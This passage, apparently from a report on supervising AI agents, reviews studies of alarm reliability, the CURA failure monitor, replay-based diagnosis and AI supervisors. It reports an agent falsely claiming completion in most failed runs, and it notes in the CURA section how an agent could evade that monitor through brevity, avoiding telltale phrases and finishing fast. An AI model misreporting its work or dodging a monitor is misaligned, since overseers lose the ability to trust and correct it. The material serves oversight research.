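| Share of answers right (74%; 90%) | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| True alarms and safe silences (54% and 92%; 78% and 97%) | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Threats detected and correct silences (87% and 69%; 93% and 89%) | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

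The third group scored significantly lower than the other two. Its members had to combine the figures with the base rate of threats to know whether silence was safe, but nobody had told them the base rate. The three groups were about equally accurate at finding threats and reported similar trust. The better figures raised scores because people made fewer needless checks and so steered better.

A person who can't tell one silence from another should check either all of them or none, depending on whether a check gains more than it loses. Du and colleagues instead regard accepting 84% of silences as close to ideal when 92% are safe. With the weaker detector, a threat was present in 2 of 26 silences, and missing one lost at most 5 points, so a check saved at most about 0.4 points on average.

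Because predictive values also depend on how common hazards are, a supervisor who moves a monitor to safer work needs new figures.

More detailed alarms don't always help. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search X-ray images of baggage for weapons. A simple alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", while a graded one added two less confident messages. When the system was 90% reliable, students outperformed the system working alone if they had the simple alarm, but did worse than the system if they had the graded one (a sensitivity, $d'$, of 1.87 compared with the system's 2.56). The graded alarm contained all the information in the simple one, so an ideal observer would have done at least as well with it. Only six students used the 90% reliable system, so the result needs repeating.

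### Being told and finding out

Being told a monitor's reliability can affect people differently from seeing its results, a difference researchers call the description-experience gap. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) studied it with a system that flagged fraudulent emails in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. Feedback on results brought both people's behavior and their reported trust closer to what the system's real reliability warranted. A stated reliability figure raised only their reported trust.

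Telling people how accurate an adviser is can still change their behaviour when it corrects a false belief. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and people didn't know its accuracy, they did worse than they would have done alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered once they knew how often it was right. A good AI adviser helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy.

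Experience has drawbacks too. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students a drone task like Du's, with feedback after every trial but no reliability figures. The detector's alarms were true 70% of the time. In the last 25 of 100 trials, students acted on an average of 54% of alarms without checking, but few students were close to that average. Thirty-one had gone to an extreme: about half of them acted on more than 90% of alarms without checking, and the rest on fewer than 10%.

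Learning was also slow. Students accepted 44% of silences without checking in the first 25 trials and 65% in the last 25, although 84% of silences were safe. Du's students, who knew the predictive values of the weaker detector, accepted 84% of its silences. The comparison is rough because the detectors differed, but it suggests that giving people accurate predictive values can save them a long period of learning.

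### Checking alarms against raw data

A supervisor who can examine the evidence behind an alarm doesn't have to guess whether it is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this in four experiments with 256 people. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The researchers varied how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

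In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was often sensible, since someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones makes the fewest errors by ignoring them all when most are false. But ignoring every alarm also means missing every real fault the system detects.

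In the second experiment, people could open a heat image that showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. Now almost nobody ignored alarms. When only 10% of alarms were true, people responded correctly to 98% of all alarms, compared with the 90% they would have got right by ignoring every one. When 90% were true, people checked less and responded correctly to 87%, slightly below the 90% they would have got right by accepting every alarm.

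Checking reduced the number of orders people completed. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, people completed 19% fewer orders than the corresponding groups in the first experiment. Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little, but when people had a third task and 10% of alarms were true, they again ignored most of them. A person watching many agents may well be as busy as people were with three tasks.

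The heat images were also always right, but a developer who checks an alarm by reading an agent's code may still miss the fault, as human reviewers often did in recent experiments. For software agents, raw data will help most when it answers the question directly, as a list of the files that a command would delete does.

### An alarm with a fixed false-alarm budget

An agent's own report is the easiest evidence to get about a run, but it can be almost useless. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and it fully solved 290. The agent ended 64 of the 71 failed runs by claiming completion and declared failure in none of them. It also claimed completion in 267 of the successful runs, so a claim of completion raised the probability of success only from 80.3% to 80.7%.

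The agent often showed signs of trouble before making a false claim, such as writing that it was going in circles. CURA is a separate program that watches for such signs and raises an alarm during the run:

1. At each step, it measures six signals. They include how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working", how much text it produces, how surprising the next screen is, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens.
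2. It puts the signals on a common scale and adds them into a risk score $S_t$, which is higher when the step looks less like one from a successful run.
3. It accumulates the scores with a version of the cumulative-sum test, $W_t = \max(0,\, W_{t-1}+S_t-0.5)$.
4. It sounds an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the researchers first decide what share of successful runs may set off a false alarm, say 10%. They then try thresholds, starting with the strictest, on successful runs that they did not use to build the signals. For each threshold, they use a statistical test to check whether the false-alarm rate is convincingly below 10%. They stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one that passed. This gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate will stay within the 10% limit, as long as future successful runs resemble the old ones. The procedure needs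 no examples of failure, but it does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

The table shows the results for three budgets. The last two columns follow from the counts.

| False-alarm budget | Failed runs detected | Successful runs flagged | Median warning before the run ended | Share of alarms that were true | Failures among silent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 71 | 7 of 290 | 42 steps | 74% | 15% |
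| 10% | 30 of 71 | 19 of 290 | 31 steps | 61% | 13% |
| 20% | 43 of 71 | 46 of 290 | 19 steps | 48% | 10% |

With a 10% budget, the probability of failure rises from 20% to 61% after an alarm, which usually comes early enough for someone to intervene. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only to 13%, so the lack of an alarm is a poor reason to skip a review.

CURA succeeds in large part because failing runs tend to be long. When the researchers tested it with successful runs they hadn't used to build it or set its threshold, it detected 41% of failures with a 10% budget. Alarms based only on the amount of text or only on the number of steps each detected 34%. CURA's advantage was larger with a 20% budget, when it detected 56%, compared with 38% for the text alarm and 47% for the step alarm.

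Some failures left no signal in the agent's behaviour. CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several programs, 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent usually finished quickly, repeated little and confidently made a false claim. In one document task, the agent perfectly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style, so an alarm triggered by hesitation or repetition could not have caught the failure.

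The threshold also doesn't transfer well. When a stronger model did the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, so a supervisor would have to set the threshold again after such a change. An agent that wanted to evade detection could also write less, avoid telltale phrases and finish quickly. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend never training an agent against its monitor.

An alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks and had a stronger model step in whenever the alarm sounded, using the 20% budget. It stepped in on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. But when they reran the 46 successful tasks that the alarm had flagged, eight failed. The net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305. This may overstate the benefit of the interventions, because chance differences between runs could explain about 13 of the changed results.

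### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A supervisor who corrects an agent's mistake and then sees it succeed can't be sure that the correction mattered, since the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by comparing the correction with a placebo. Their agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. When a run failed, an AI model read the whole record and named one step and one action that should replace the agent's own. The test then ran as follows:

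1. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step.
2. It carries out the corrected action and lets the same agent continue alone. It does this five times.
3. It restores the same state again and repeats the agent's original action, also five times. This is the placebo.
4. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo.

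In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an email whose required content was missing or incomplete. Most models proposed a better email at step 43. For seven of them, the agent then succeeded in all five replays, compared with one in five placebo replays, a causal repair of 80 percentage points. Another model identified the refund one step earlier as the error and changed its amount. With that change, the agent failed in every replay, although it succeeded in three of five placebo replays.

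Five replays per condition are few for diagnosing a single case, so a supervisor who needs to settle one should run more. With five, a difference as large as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and one as large as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 about 17% of the time.

Across 62 failed runs, the 13 models' average causal repair ranged from 32 to 51 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent succeeded in 28% of placebo replays, in which the program restored the shop at a random step and changed nothing. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis could have seemed to work that often.

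A successful replay shows that a change would have helped, but it doesn't necessarily identify the original cause. If an agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step might work. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A company could restore a copy of its database, but it couldn't undo emails that customers have already read.

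Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Each model watched 87 recorded runs, 62 of which were going to fail, without knowing how they would end. It could replace one irreversible action per run.

| AI supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Gain in success rate on failing runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
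| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but rescued fewer than half. Their false alarms did no measurable harm, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. False alarms would matter more where failure is rare. If one run in 100 were going to fail, these rates imply that about 20% of Claude Haiku 5.5's interventions and 3% of GPT-6 Luna's would be in failing runs. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from 25 successful runs. One false alarm in 25 is compatible with any true rate up to about 20%.

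A supervisor that is good at explaining failures afterwards may not be as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on causal repair when it read the complete records of failed runs, but only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear gap. A company choosing an AI supervisor should therefore test it on live runs, including ones that are going well.

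### Planted faults and random audits

A supervisor can measure how well a team's reviewers catch faults by planting known ones, as researchers do. Airport security staff do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

Suppose a team plants 20 faults in an agent's code, and a reviewer finds 14 of them along with 14 real faults. The reviewer's detection rate is about 70%, so the code probably contained about 20 real faults (14/0.7), of which six remain. The estimate is rough, because finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a detection rate from 46% to 88%. That range alone would put the number of real faults between 16 and 31.

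Planted faults also have to be as hard to find as real ones. A team that planted only faults like the refund error in the Python experiment, which most programmers fixed, would greatly overestimate its reviewers. Planting many faults could cause the same problem by keeping reviewers more alert than usual, since baggage screening is difficult partly because real threats are rare.

Random audits can estimate a reviewer's detection rate without imitating real faults. Suppose a reviewer rejects 50 faulty jobs and approves 1,000 others. A second, more careful reviewer checks 100 of the approved jobs at random and finds faults in four. About 40 of the 1,000 approved jobs are then probably faulty, so the first reviewer caught about 50 of 90 faulty jobs, or 56%. The 95% confidence interval for the fault rate among approved jobs is 1.1% to 9.9%, which puts the first reviewer's detection rate between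 about 34% and 82%.

An audit must include jobs that nobody found suspicious, or it will repeat the problem of selective observation. In CURA, for example, with a 10% budget, a random sample of 50 silent runs would contain about six or seven failures, many of them quick, confident failures that the alarm can't detect. The audit's accuracy also depends on the second reviewer, because any failures that reviewer misses make the first reviewer look better.

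### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When no reviewer is reliable enough to serve as the standard, two imperfect reviewers can still give an estimate. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two people review the same code separately. The first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's faults. If they also found half of all the faults, their 15 imply a total of 30:

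$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

If one reviewer finds $n_1 = 20$ faults, another finds $n_2 = 15$, and $m = 10$ of these are the same, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2 / m = 30$. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so they both missed about five. With counts this small, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

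The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first found it. If reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the estimate is too low. Suppose code contains 100 faults, half of them like the refund error, which 75% of reviewers catch, and half like the timetable error, which 8% catch. Each reviewer finds 41.5 faults on average, and about 28 of these are found by both, nearly all of them the easy kind. The formula gives a total of about 60, which suggests that both reviewers missed only about six faults, when they actually missed about 45.

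The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for wrong calculations, because they will have few findings in common. A team can test for shared blind spots by planting some faults that it expects to be hard to find and seeing whether both reviewers miss the same ones.
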